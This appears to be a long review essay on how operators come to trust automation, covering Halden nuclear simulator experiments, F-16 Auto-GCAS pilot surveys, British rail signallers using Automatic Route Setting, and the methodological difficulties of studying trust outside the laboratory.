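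Another Halden experiment, in 2009, did let automation run most of the plant. The automation took the reactor from a cold start to 50% power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers searched the results for moments when poor awareness and poor performance suggested that operators had fallen out of the loop, and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected harm was absent. However, the experiment was exploratory and varied staffing, displays and the complexity of the scenarios. It is some evidence that highly automated operation is not always disastrous, but it does not show how the same crews would have performed with less automation.

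### What counts as an automation failure?

The argument over the stuck valve broadened when Skraaning and Jamieson published *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which drew fifteen commentaries. They argue that researchers define automation failure too narrowly or too broadly to know which failures fairly test a prediction. A narrow definition counts only the machine's own breakdown. The broad one, which they attribute to Sebok and Wickens (2017), counts any unexpected behaviour by the automation. A procedure system that halts halfway through a test would seem to meet the broad definition, which weakens Wickens's later objection that the automation had not failed.

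Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, uses the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of what the narrow definition misses. The automation worked as its designers intended, but it received unreliable input and became uncontrollable. Skraaning and Jamieson sort such events into three groups:

- elementary failures, in which the automation itself breaks down, for example through a programming error or a loss of power
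- systemic failures, in which it works as designed but something around it goes wrong, such as a faulty sensor or a second automatic system that interferes
- breakdowns in interaction, in which the design misleads the people using it, for example by changing mode without their noticing

The groups give researchers more kinds of failure to test. The assumption had been that nearly all experiments use a sudden, unexplained loss of the machine. Kanaan and Donmez checked driving studies and found that most of those they could classify used hidden or unexpected modes. Only two used systemic failures, so the driving studies did lack variety, though their usual failure was not the one assumed.

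Other commentators doubted that classifying failures was the right task. Mumaw, in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), argues that human factors specialists should focus on how the display conveys what the automation is doing, whether it has failed or is working as designed. Chiou, in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), compares the confusion over automation failure to the confusion over trust in automation and recommends accepting several definitions. That is sensible as long as researchers who disagree about a result say which definition they are using. Wickens and Jamieson could both be right about the valve if they mean different things by "failure".

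The wider definition makes the 2020 study more relevant to control rooms but not a better test of the original prediction. The meta-analysis measured performance after the automation broke down completely, so a null result with a different kind of failure can't contradict it. Such a result can suggest that the prediction covers fewer failures than its name implies, which would matter to a plant designer if most failures in service are systemic. Skraaning and Jamieson concede that they don't yet know whether people respond differently to different kinds of failure.

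New experiments at Halden are meant to find out. Skraaning describes a compact simulator of a small modular reactor in which single operators face systemic failures, such as automation that pursues its own goals while masking a fault in the plant. Testing one person at a time removes the crew, which was part of the realism of the earlier studies, but makes participants easier to find and their responses easier to interpret. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) draws on experiments with licensed operators at Halden and on records of training sessions, and has a programme that collects data on nuclear tasks from novices and people with operating experience. The lumberjack dispute lacks a comparison in which both groups do the same task.

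### When displays of the machine's workings help

Halden researchers also tested whether operators benefit from automation transparency, the principle that displays should show the automation's responsibilities, current actions and goals. In other fields, "transparent" can mean the opposite, describing a system that users never notice. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, warn that the two meanings are easy to confuse. They report that the developers of the 737 MAX deliberately made the system involved in the crashes transparent in the second sense.

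Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) describe three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope simulators in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. In two of them, displays showed how automatic devices that each control a small part of the plant were working. These devices included interlocks, which block dangerous actions, and controllers, which regulate values such as temperature and pressure. This transparency improved the operators' performance. The benefit did not appear in the third experiment, where an automated agent took over carrying out procedures and its own displays showed what it was doing.

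All three experiments had real operators and a realistic control room, yet the result for one kind of automation did not hold for another. A designer who knew only the first two experiments might have expected an agent with a good display to help just as much. The reason for the difference is uncertain, because both the agent's role and its displays were new, and the third experiment may have missed a benefit.

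Jamieson and Skraaning have complained that colleagues gave these findings a prize but attacked their study of the lumberjack effect, although both came from the same setting and used similar methods. Critics who accept Halden's crews and simulators when an effect appears should also accept them when it doesn't. But a small study that finds no effect is less informative than one that detects a benefit, because it may have been too small or may have tested the wrong thing.

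Transparency may also increase trust less than designers hope. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed experiments on a US military model of how software agents should explain themselves. Transparency clearly affected trust in some experiments, but in another the effects appeared only in particular parts of the data. They add that trust has many sources besides the information on a display. An operator may trust an agent because it has run the same procedure correctly for years, or distrust it because of a story from another plant.

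## What do operators of a system already in service reveal?

Unlike the crews at Halden, who knew that no real reactor depended on them, people who operate a system already in service face real consequences, and they may have used the system for years. Two field studies examined such operators. One followed American fighter pilots as they got used to a system that takes control of an F-16 about to hit the ground. The other observed British rail signallers working alongside software that sets routes for trains. Both studies score 3 on every scale of the R3 rubric.

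### How Auto-GCAS takes over an F-16

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground. They may have lost track of which way is up, or fainted because a hard turn drained the blood from their heads. A warning is no use to an unconscious pilot, and a disoriented one may miss it or pull the wrong way. The US Air Force and its partners therefore spent decades developing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which acts without waiting for the pilot. It entered service in September 2014 (Lachance, 2015, *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*).

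Auto-GCAS uses a digital map of the terrain and the aircraft's flight path to work out how much time remains to avoid the ground. When 1.5 seconds remain, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 G and returns control to the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list the system's three design principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid a collision. Putting collision avoidance last makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and it can't protect them if its interruptions lead them to do so.

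The figure of 1.5 seconds came from flight tests. Pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The researchers used these results to estimate when pilots would stop considering an automatic recovery premature. They defined the "nuisance budget" as the time between that moment and the last moment at which the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground. At 250 metres a second, an aircraft covers 375 metres in 1.5 seconds. Earlier designers had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but a height that is safe in level flight can be fatal in a steep dive.

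Pilots can see a recovery coming. The head-up display, which projects information into the pilot's forward view, shows two chevrons (arrowheads that point at each other), one on the left and one on the right. They move inwards as the danger grows and meet when the system takes over.

### What 15 test pilots thought of it

Before Auto-GCAS entered service, researchers used an online questionnaire and interviews of 20 to 60 minutes to study 15 test pilots who had flown with it. These pilots cared most about false alarms, and Lyons and colleagues consider the system's ability to avoid them the main reason the pilots trusted it. Pilots also trusted it because it had performed well in tests, because the chevrons helped them anticipate its actions, and because its manoeuvre resembled the one they had learnt.

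Koltai, Ho and colleagues give a fuller account of the same pilots, with more signs of trouble, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*. Some pilots thought Auto-GCAS would be good for their colleagues but that they themselves were too competent to need it. Three said it would change how they flew, and one reported flying lower more comfortably. Pilots also disagreed about whether the chevrons should be on by default. The chevrons give pilots time to pull up before the system does, but pilots could also use them to judge how close to the ground they can fly.

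Koltai and colleagues also asked the pilots to plot their initial and final trust on a graph against how capable they thought the system was. A diagonal line marked the points where trust matched capability. The 11 who completed the graph tended to place their initial trust well below the line and their final trust just below it, which Koltai and colleagues interpret as calibration with some remaining healthy scepticism. But the pilots judged both trust and capability themselves, so a pilot who overestimated Auto-GCAS and trusted it accordingly would also have ended up on the line. They also had to recall their initial trust after a median of two and a half years of working with the system.

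These pilots had helped to test the system, so they may have been unusually fond of it. Koltai and colleagues acknowledged this bias and recommended studying ordinary pilots once the system was in service.

### Three years with operational pilots

For that study, Joseph Lyons and his colleagues at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) surveyed and interviewed F-16 pilots at their bases between 2015 and 2018. The survey measured trust by asking pilots to rate four statements, such as "I can count on Auto-GCAS to work when needed", on a seven-point scale. Lyons summarises all three years in *Trust Research in AFRL* (2021).

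| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
| Activation rate | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |
| Events and changes | An early rescue; some units fly with the system off | A student's rescue on video; practice recoveries in training; a new kind of nuisance | More rescues known; system part of the pilot curriculum; a fix for the nuisance on its way |

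Lyons describes trust in words rather than average ratings, so we can't tell how many points trust rose or how much pilots' trust still varied at the end.

The activation rate appears to be the share of pilots who had ever experienced an activation, not the share of flights on which the system took over, since about 12% of pilots in the first survey reported an activation. That share grows over time even if the system activates no more often. If 10% of the pilots who had never experienced an activation had their first each year, the share would be 10% after one year, 19% after two and 27% after three. The actual figures rose only a little faster.

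It is also unclear how many pilots took part in more than one year. The researchers planned a longitudinal study and returned to six bases in the second year, but pilots change units, so the same people may not have been there. Lyons (2017), in *Trust in Automation Research*, analyses the first two years as separate samples and lists the loss of participants over time as one of the difficulties. The table adds up to 721 surveys and interviews, whereas Lyons puts the number of F-16 pilots at about 500. Some pilots must therefore have taken part at least twice, but they may have done a survey and an interview in the same year. The results show that pilots as a group came to trust the system more, which is weaker evidence than seeing trust increase in individual pilots.

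### What a laboratory would have missed

Even in the third year, when trust was "very high and universal", about two thirds of pilots had never had Auto-GCAS take over. Most pilots must therefore have based their trust on something other than having the system rescue or interrupt them.

Stories of rescues were one source of pilots' trust. The first rescue, over Syria, made the news in February 2015, and by April 2017 there had been four. Lyons describes a student's rescue, captured on video, as the tipping point. AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* describes declassified cockpit footage of one such rescue during training. The pilot fainted in an 8-G pull, and his F-16 accelerated towards supersonic speed, upside down with its nose 55 degrees below the horizon, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. In a typical laboratory experiment, participants learn about a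 machine from their own trials and from what the experimenter tells them, without stories or videos of it saving people they know.

Stories can also mislead. During the earlier study of test pilots, Koltai and colleagues came across gossip that Auto-GCAS didn't work, based on the crash of an aircraft that didn't have it. Some pilots believed they had flown with the system when they had flown with something else. A survey would have counted their opinions as experience of the system.

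Pilots also considered why faults happened, not just how often. The many errors in the first year caused uncertainty, but what mattered to pilots was the technical explanation. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) found that pilots attributed faults to hardware problems, and include this among the factors that shaped trust. A pilot who blames a faulty part can still trust the design. Students who see a gauge give a wrong reading usually have no maintenance crew to ask, so the same error may reduce their trust more.

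The reputation of the people behind the system also affected trust. Test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that their high opinion of the teams that developed Auto-GCAS had made them trust it more, even before they flew with it. Operational pilots thought highly of the Air Force's testers, which helped in the first year. An experimenter who introduces an unnamed "automated aid" removes this source of trust, usually on purpose.

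Unit policies make reliance harder to measure. In the first year, some units flew with Auto-GCAS off, and others turned it off for formation flying. A researcher who used the switch as a behavioural measure of trust would have recorded pilots as distrusting the system when they were following orders.

Now that researchers know about these influences, they could test several of them in a laboratory. They could show a rescue video to half the participants, or tell some that a loose cable caused an error and others that the software did. But an experimenter who had never spoken to a squadron would have had little reason to choose these factors.

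How far these findings apply to AI is debatable, because Auto-GCAS is conventional automation with a single manoeuvre and a fixed trigger. Stories, policies and reputations don't depend on how the software works, so they should also affect trust in an AI system that a hospital or an air force adopts. The pilots' growing sense that they could predict the system applies less readily to AI. Someone who has felt one Auto-GCAS recovery knows roughly what the next will be like, whereas an AI that handles many kinds of cases may do well on one and badly on the next.

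### Why the rise in trust has no single cause

The pilots attributed the rise in trust to the rescues, but several other things changed during the same three years. In the second year, pilots were told to practise with the Pilot Activated Recovery System, which let them trigger a recovery themselves and feel what it was like. By the third year, the system was part of the pilot curriculum and more pilots had experienced a real activation. Each of these changes could have raised trust without the rescues, and the published results don't compare pilots who had seen the video with pilots who hadn't.

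These influences are hard to separate, as the nuisance problem shows. Concern about it was growing in the second year, but trust rose. In the third year a fix was coming, and pilots understood the problem and could predict it. The promise of a fix may have restored some trust, or pilots may by then have valued the system too much to mind the problem.

The researchers also worked with the system's engineers to improve it. Giardina, in *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust*, reports that they passed on what they learnt about when the system interfered with flying. The study itself may therefore have helped to raise trust. Lyons also advises organisations that introduce new technology to share success stories and videos.

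Finally, the number of survey responses fell by 46% between the first and third years, and the number of interviews by 39%. Suppose that in the first year 77 pilots rated their trust at 6 out of 7 and the other 65 rated it at 3, for an average of 4.6. If only the first 77 replied in the third year, the average would rise to 6 even though no pilot's trust had changed. This example is extreme, and the face-to-face interviews showed the same trend as the surveys, but a milder version of the effect is quite plausible. Pilots who had learnt to fly the F-16 with Auto-GCAS may also have replaced some of the older sceptics.

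Higher trust isn't necessarily better calibrated. There are videos of the system preventing crashes, but none of crashes it failed to prevent. To judge calibration, researchers would need to know how often the system activated needlessly or failed to act. Lyons notes that people knew little about activations outside the test programme, which is one reason the study collected data on them.

The survey looked for signs of the misuse that had worried the test pilots by including statements about aggressive flying, such as "Auto-GCAS allows me to fly lower to the ground". Pilots who trusted the system more were not significantly more likely to agree with these statements (the correlations were 0.14 in the first year and 0.18 in the second). This is mildly reassuring, although pilots might hesitate to admit to risky flying in an Air Force survey. By the third year, training for strafing (firing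 at targets on the ground in a dive) used the chevrons. Pilots were using them as a flying aid, as some test pilots had feared, but with their instructors' approval.

### Rail signallers and automatic route setting

The rail study examined a much older system and recorded what operators did as well as what they thought. Automatic Route Setting (ARS) has run on parts of the British rail network for several decades. It reads the timetable, sets a route for each train and decides which train goes first when some are late. Like Auto-GCAS, it is conventional automation. It doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict the route from experience. They can turn ARS off completely but rarely do. More often they block it on one stretch of track or set a route before it does.

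Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, point out that laboratory experiments usually let participants choose only whether to use the automation. They wanted to know whether signallers who trusted ARS more would intervene less often, watch it less closely and spend more time on other things.

The researchers chose two workstations in each of four signalling centres and observed three 90-minute sessions at every workstation, always from 4:30 to 6 p.m., when the timetable was the same. Three signallers happened to be on duty for two sessions each, so the 24 sessions covered 21 signallers. All were men who had worked with ARS for at least five years. The observer recorded the signaller's activity every five seconds, or 1,080 times a session.

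| Activity | What counted | Average share of time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watching the screens and doing nothing else | 48% | 16–73% |
| Intervening | Using the trackerball or the system's keyboard | 9% | 1–19% |
| Planning | Consulting timetables or information about delays | 11% | 3–23% |
| Communicating | Telephone calls and talk about current traffic | 8% | 0–21% |
| Quiet time | Anything unrelated to signalling, such as reading a newspaper | 22% | 4–66% |

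The researcher distinguished active monitoring, in which the signaller sat up, from passive monitoring, in which he leant back. Signallers often intervened after leaning back for a while, so they were still following the traffic. No one went longer than 4 minutes 35 seconds without doing signalling work. These observations are evidence against the worry that people who work with reliable automation for years will stop checking it, although the signallers may have checked more than usual with a researcher beside them. The researcher's presence also affected the measure of quiet time, which included conversations with the researcher.

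After the session, each signaller rated 19 statements about ARS on a five-point scale. The average response to "I trust ARS" was neutral, and three signallers strongly disagreed. Yet only one signaller chose to work without it. The other answers explain how the rest could rely on a system they didn't especially trust. All the signallers agreed that ARS works well when trains run normally, but they strongly disagreed that it works well during disruption, and most considered it less competent than themselves. They let it do the routine work and stepped in when they expected it to go wrong. Their reliance looks well calibrated, which a reader could not tell from the neutral trust rating alone.

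### How trust differed between signallers

To relate trust to behaviour, Balfe and colleagues rated each signaller low, medium or high on each activity, relative to the others observed at the same workstation. They left out two sessions with significant disruption and counted the three repeated signallers only once, leaving 19 signallers. They used t-tests, which compare the averages of two groups, to see whether the low and high groups answered each statement differently.

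Signallers with low and high levels of monitoring gave similar answers. The eight signallers who intervened little and the five who intervened a lot differed significantly on seven of the 19 statements. Those who intervened less were more likely to say that they trusted ARS, could rely on it, and understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. They also found it more predictable, felt more certain that it would deal with unfamiliar situations, and were more likely to say that it gave explicit information about its intentions. Signallers with a lot of quiet time differed from those with little on two statements, one about how easy ARS is to understand and the other about having confidence in a decision that the signaller is unsure of.

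Responses differed between the intervention groups on only one of Balfe and colleagues' six statements about reliability and competence, but on two of their three statements about understanding. Laboratory experiments had suggested that reliability and competence were the main sources of trust. Balfe and colleagues therefore suggest that understanding and feedback may matter more in real safety-critical systems, and that trust in real automation may be "fundamentally distinct" from trust in laboratory automation.

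The data are too weak to support so strong a contrast. The two groups differed by about 1.6 standard deviations on "I understand how ARS works" and by about 1.4 on "I can rely on ARS to function as it is supposed to", and a sample of 13 people is too small to tell these gaps apart. Testing 19 statements for three activities also means 57 tests. If trust and behaviour were unrelated, about three would reach significance by chance. Nine did, so there is probably some link. But the smallest p-value was about .016, far above the .0009 threshold that the usual strict correction for 57 tests requires, so it would be unwise to read much into which nine statements they were.

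One of the nine suggests that signallers who like ARS may instead rate it higher on everything, including how easy it is to understand. ARS doesn't tell signallers which route it will set, yet those who intervened less were more likely to agree that it "gives explicit information on its intended actions". The software was the same for everyone, so the two groups can't have received different feedback from it.

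Behaviour in a single session was not always typical of the signaller. One man, observed twice at the same workstation with trains running smoothly both times, intervened far more in one session than in the other, so his group could have depended on the day he was observed. Even if signallers who understand ARS do intervene less, they may have come to understand it by letting it run. Balfe and colleagues also didn't measure delays, so the study doesn't show whether the signallers who intervened most were wasting effort or keeping the trains on time.

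### When everyone's system is equally reliable

A more basic reason to doubt the contrast with laboratory findings is that all the signallers used the same system, with much the same reliability. An experimenter can give two groups aids that differ in reliability, which will usually produce a difference in trust. Among the signallers, reliability could be the main reason they use ARS at all and still not explain why one intervenes more than another.

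Statisticians call this problem restriction of range. A correlation shrinks when one of the two things it connects varies less than usual. If the underlying relationship is a straight line and nothing else changes, the size of the reduction follows from a formula:

- correlation at work = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the correlation in the laboratory, and u is the spread of reliability at work divided by its spread in the laboratory. Suppose reliability has the same effect on trust in both settings, and the two correlate at 0.60 in the laboratory. If reliability varies only a fifth as much at work (u = 0.2), the correlation there falls to 0.15, which a study of 19 people would almost certainly fail to detect. If reliability doesn't vary at all at work, the correlation disappears.

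Signallers can still differ in how reliable they think ARS is, which is what the questionnaire measured. But they agreed closely on some of the most relevant statements, such as the one about its performance in normal running. Their understanding of ARS could vary more, because it depends on each person's training and curiosity. A study like this tends to identify the factors operators disagree about, even if something they all take for granted matters more. Balfe and colleagues reasoned similarly, expecting other factors to emerge because signalling systems have to be highly reliable.

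The F-16 surveys support this interpretation because they gave the opposite result. Pilots rated the statement "I understand how Auto-GCAS works", which is almost identical to the one in the rail study. In the first year, understanding correlated with trust at only 0.23, compared with 0.63 for the system's performance. After Lyons accounted for other factors, understanding made no clear contribution in either of the first two years, while performance was the strongest predictor in both. Lyons suggests that ratings of understanding in the second year were probably too high to distinguish one pilot from another. If so, restriction of range again affected the result, this time by hiding the effect of understanding.

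Both groups were experts who used real systems at work, so realism can't explain why performance stood out in one study and understanding in the other. The age of the systems might explain it, since Auto-GCAS was new and pilots had heard conflicting stories about how well it worked, whereas signallers had had years to agree on what ARS could do. The studies also measured different things. The rail study related opinions to behaviour, while the F-16 survey related one set of ratings to another. In that survey, "I can count on Auto-GCAS to work when needed" is so similar to "Auto-GCAS is reliable" that a strong correlation was almost inevitable.

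If a railway can't easily make ARS more reliable, helping signallers understand it may still be the most practical way to influence how they use it. But neither study compared operators whose systems differed in reliability, so we can't tell from them whether understanding matters more than reliability.

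## What does a study lose when it leaves the laboratory?

The researchers who studied F-16 pilots and rail signallers could not choose how reliable the systems were or when they would fail. In studies of real work, it is also often the case that nobody knows which decisions were right, the system changes before the study ends, and researchers have to take the participants they can get. All of these problems have partial remedies, and some of the best come from a hospital where researchers slipped test cases into the daily work.

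### Too few errors to learn from

Suppose a new version of the controllers' aid recommends turns instead of just sounding alerts. One recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, and each controller sees 40 in a shift. Over 20 shifts, twelve controllers will see 9,600 recommendations (12 × 20 × 40), of which about 10 will be wrong, fewer than one per controller. If the errors occur at random, each controller has a 45% chance of seeing none (0.999 to the power of 800), so about five of the twelve will provide no data on how they handle errors. Most of the others will see exactly one, and will score either 0% or 100% for catching errors. For each controller to see ten on average, the study would have to last about 250 shifts, roughly a working year.

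In a desktop test, researchers could make a third of the recommendations wrong, so a student would meet 30 errors in 90 recommendations. But people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common, as the radiologists did with cancers, so the student might catch a larger share than a controller who almost never sees one. The clinic missed 15 of the cancers that Evans and colleagues slipped into its workload, but seven of those 15 were found by all six radiologists in the later session, where cancer was common, so those seven were evidently not too faint to see.

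The same happens in computer security. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had participants handle 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the lowest rate. A better filter may therefore make people worse at catching the attacks that get through. Even this experiment had few errors to analyze, since each person at the lowest rate received only three attacks.

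The low prevalence effect seems to persist even when hazards are dangerous. In the experiments reported in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, people missed fewer hazards the more dangerous they looked, but they still missed highly dangerous hazards more often when these were rare.

How long people have been working can also affect whether they notice a failure. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), the automation failed once in a 30-minute session. Among people who steered, managed fuel and watched the engines at the same time, more noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than when it came in the last ten. People who only watched the engines did equally well in both periods. This fits the conclusion of a later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), that complacency sets in when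 manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A controller on a long, busy shift has many such tasks.

These results are a reason to distrust miss rates from experiments with many planted errors, particularly for very reliable systems. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, a report for the US nuclear regulator, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues point out that much research on trust uses automation of moderate or even low reliability, which a nuclear plant is unlikely to have. Comparisons between two displays may carry over to real work better. Evans and colleagues cite laboratory work in which the rarity of disease did not change how well radiologists could tell diseased from healthy cases, but seems to have changed how readily they called a case suspicious. An experimenter who counts both missed errors and false suspicions might still learn which display is better,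 even if neither display's miss rate would be the same at work.

Tests with real equipment can also be too short to expose rare errors. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) describes how the American Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war, killing three people. Tests before the war had included a few attempts to intercept aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. During the war, friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of missions, many with features that the tests had lacked. Patriot's operators had time to notice that the targets were not missiles, but their training had taught them to trust the system.

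One remedy is to record whether controllers look at the traffic before accepting a recommendation. The researchers have 9,600 chances to observe this, while the twelve controllers will meet only about ten wrong recommendations. Checking doesn't guarantee that a controller would catch an error, but she is unlikely to catch many without it.

Researchers can also change what people expect of automation without adding errors. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) had participants do simulated air traffic control with automation that missed one conflict. They told participants how reliable to expect the automation to be at different times. Trust grew until the failure, and participants detected the failure better if it came when they expected low reliability. In a real control room, researchers could compare ordinary periods with those when controllers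 have reason to expect trouble, such as thunderstorms, but the storms would also make traffic harder to manage, so it would be difficult to isolate the effect of expectation.

Accident reports are a limited source of data on how often pilots miss unexpected events. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) wanted to use them for this purpose in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*. In nearly all the relevant reports, the pilots had eventually noticed the event, and without video or eye tracking it was very difficult to tell how long they had taken.

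### Only one first failure

Even if researchers can cause a failure, they can surprise each participant with it only once, because afterward the participant knows that the system can fail and that the study includes failures. Wickens and colleagues call truly surprising events "black swans", which people may miss altogether, and merely unexpected ones "gray swans", which people tend to notice late.

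*Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009) pooled 26 studies, mostly in simulators, in which pilots had no warning of an event such as another aircraft on the runway. Pilots missed 48% of first events and 29% of later ones. These rates come from adding up the counts across studies, so 1 miss in 5 events and 30 misses in 50 would combine to 31 in 55.

The whole difference came from events outside the window, where pilots missed 50% of first events and 23% of later ones. They missed 41% of both first and later events on the instrument panel. Hooey and colleagues suggest that pilots expect instruments to fail now and then, so even the first failure was not a complete surprise. Part of the gap for outside events may be due to cockpit displays, since many of the first events came from studies with a display that shows the flight path as a tunnel and draws the pilot's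 eyes down into the cockpit. Without this display, pilots missed 33% of first outside events, so surprise probably accounts for less than the full 27-point gap.

Each person can experience the aid's first failure only once, so a within-subject design can't compare two displays on it. Twelve controllers would give six observations for each display. Controllers also talk to each other, so once the aid makes an alarming mistake on the morning shift, the afternoon shift will hear about it, and the researchers may have no first failures left to observe.

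In a simulator, researchers can save an unexpected event for the last run of the day, after everything else has gone smoothly. They can also publish the raw counts of how many pilots noticed it and how many didn't, so that others can pool the results across studies. Pooling gives more stable estimates, but it combines studies with uncontrolled differences in pilots, tasks and equipment.

### When nobody knows the right answer

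To score calibration, researchers need to know how often the system was right. In a laboratory they know because they chose the answers. At work, acting on the system's advice can prevent them from seeing whether it was right. If the system recommends turning an aircraft to avoid another and the controller orders the turn, the two aircraft never get close, and researchers can only estimate from the radar tracks whether they would have.

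In medicine, researchers often learn the correct diagnosis for only some patients. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans, 20 of which show cancer. It flags 60 scans, including 15 of the cancers, and the hospital does biopsies on those 60 patients only. Researchers will soon know that a quarter of the flags were right, so they can judge whether doctors trust the flags too much. But they won't know about the five cancers among the 940 scans that the AI didn't flag. They could therefore study compliance with the AI's warnings, but not whether doctors were right to rely on the AI when it gave no warning.

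Waiting helps researchers establish the correct diagnosis. In their mammogram study, Evans and colleagues counted a case as healthy only if the woman had no sign of cancer for at least two years afterwards. The cancers were either confirmed by biopsy at the time or visible in hindsight on an earlier mammogram that someone had read as normal. Few researchers studying a new AI can wait that long, and the hospital may have replaced the software by then.

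A quicker method is to ask experts to review the decisions, as experienced controllers did with the false alerts in West Africa. The reviewers should not know what happened later. Evans and colleagues cite estimates of missed cancers ranging from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether reviewers knew the patient had turned out to have cancer. Reviewers should also see a sample of cases in which the system gave no alert, or the review, like the biopsies, will leave those cases unchecked.

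### A system that changes during the study

In the laboratory, an experimenter can keep the aid the same for every participant. In service, engineers fix faults, managers rewrite rules and instructors change the training, as happened with the F-16's collision avoidance system. Suppose controllers rate their trust in an aid in the second week, the developer halves its error rate in the sixth, and the ratings are higher in the twelfth. The controllers may have adjusted their trust appropriately to the improved aid, or their trust may have risen through familiarity, regardless of the update.

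AI adds a further difficulty. Razin and Alexander argue that many AI systems don't fit testers' traditional assumption that a system stays much the same after testing. These systems may improve as they learn, or get worse as the world changes and no longer matches their training data. Razin and Alexander recommend testing both the system and people's trust in it repeatedly, for as long as it is in use.

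Researchers could ask the developer to freeze the software, but withholding a safety fix to keep a study controlled would be wrong. They can instead keep a dated log of every change to the software, rules and training, and report results separately for each version. Because version numbers don't reveal drift, researchers could also test the system every month on the same set of old cases and on recent cases with known answers. The recent cases are needed because an unchanged model will give the same results on the old ones even if it has become less accurate on new ones.

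### Who takes part and who is watching

Access to experts takes time and depends on other people's goodwill. Koltai and colleagues had 18 months to study 15 test pilots who had flown the F-16's collision avoidance system. The researchers were in Los Angeles, and the pilots worked as far away as Virginia. Because the pilots took part as Air Force personnel on duty, the researchers could not pay them. The researchers had planned two-hour interviews, but the pilots were too busy, so they used an online questionnaire followed by an hour's conversation instead. They also had to learn the technology and the pilots' jargon before they could ask sensible questions.

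The researchers depended on well-connected insiders to get onto air bases and recruit pilots. This is often the only way to get access, but it means that someone with an interest in the system may influence who takes part. All 15 pilots were born in the United States. Some of them thought pilots from other countries would be more inclined to obey the system, but the researchers could not test this because they had not managed to recruit any foreign pilots.

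Relying on volunteers can distort the results even if nobody selects the participants. Suppose a centre has 30 controllers, half of whom like the aid. If ten of the 15 who like it volunteer and only two of the others do, 83% of the participants will like the aid, compared with 50% of all the controllers. Evans and colleagues largely avoided this problem by enrolling a whole practice of 14 radiologists. Where that is impossible, researchers can draw names at random from the staff list and record who declines. If the system keeps logs, and staff and managers agree to this use of the data, researchers can also check whether those who declined override the aid more often than participants do.

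People may also behave differently because they know someone is studying them. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but they didn't know which mammograms were tests, and each saw only about eight tests in nine months. None reported recognising one as a test while reading it. The rail signallers had an observer sitting next to them, which is much harder to forget. Automatic logs are less conspicuous, but operators may fear that managers will use the logs to discipline them.

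Koltai and colleagues took the opposite approach and got to know the pilots, joining them at meals and conferences. They believe this earned the pilots' trust. The familiarity probably made the interviews franker, but pilots might also have found it harder to criticise the system to researchers who had befriended them and the system's engineers.

### Questions in the middle of work

In an experiment, the researcher can pause after every trial to ask for a trust rating, but an air traffic controller at work can't stop the traffic to give one. Filling in a twelve-statement questionnaire after each of the 40 recommendations she receives in a shift would take her 40 minutes, at five seconds a statement. A single question each time would take just over three minutes in total, but it would still interrupt her 40 times, perhaps while two aircraft were converging. It might also remind her to check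 the aid, which would change the behaviour under study.

Razin and Alexander recommend short surveys during a task and long ones before and after it or between missions. They warn that too many questions of either kind tire people and lead to careless answers. For the controllers, this might mean one question at each break and the full questionnaire once a month. This schedule would lose detail, because a rating at the end of a shift averages over everything that happened, and the controller may have forgotten how she felt about a particular recommendation.

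Researchers can use sensors to record participants continuously without asking them anything. Watkins and colleagues measured brain activity and heart rate while participants worked in a simulated control room, but they used these measures to track workload and relied on questionnaires to measure trust.

### Errors nobody may plant and data nobody may share

Researchers can make up for the rarity of errors by planting some, as Evans and colleagues did. Their 100 test mammograms, half of them with cancer, had invented names and records. A block kept the test cases out of the official results, and a radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report learnt that the patient was not real. An ethics board approved the study, and the radiologists consented beforehand. The researchers found the process laborious, but they suggest that hospitals could do it routinely to check quality.

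Even so, the researchers could not run the experiment they wanted, in which only the rarity of cancer would differ. If half the mammograms in the clinic had shown cancer, the radiologists would have known at once that something was wrong. The researchers also could not make cancer as rare in the laboratory as it was in the clinic. With a cancer rate of 1%, each radiologist would have had to read 5,000 mammograms to see 50 cancers. That would have taken about 150 hours, since the laboratory session covered 100 mammograms in about three hours.

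The method works because a mammogram can wait, and someone can intercept a report before it affects a patient. An air traffic controller acts within seconds, and a phantom aircraft on the screen could lead her to direct a real one into danger. A false recommendation from an aid in live use could do the same. Researchers studying such systems have to plant errors in a simulator or study only the errors that occur on their own.

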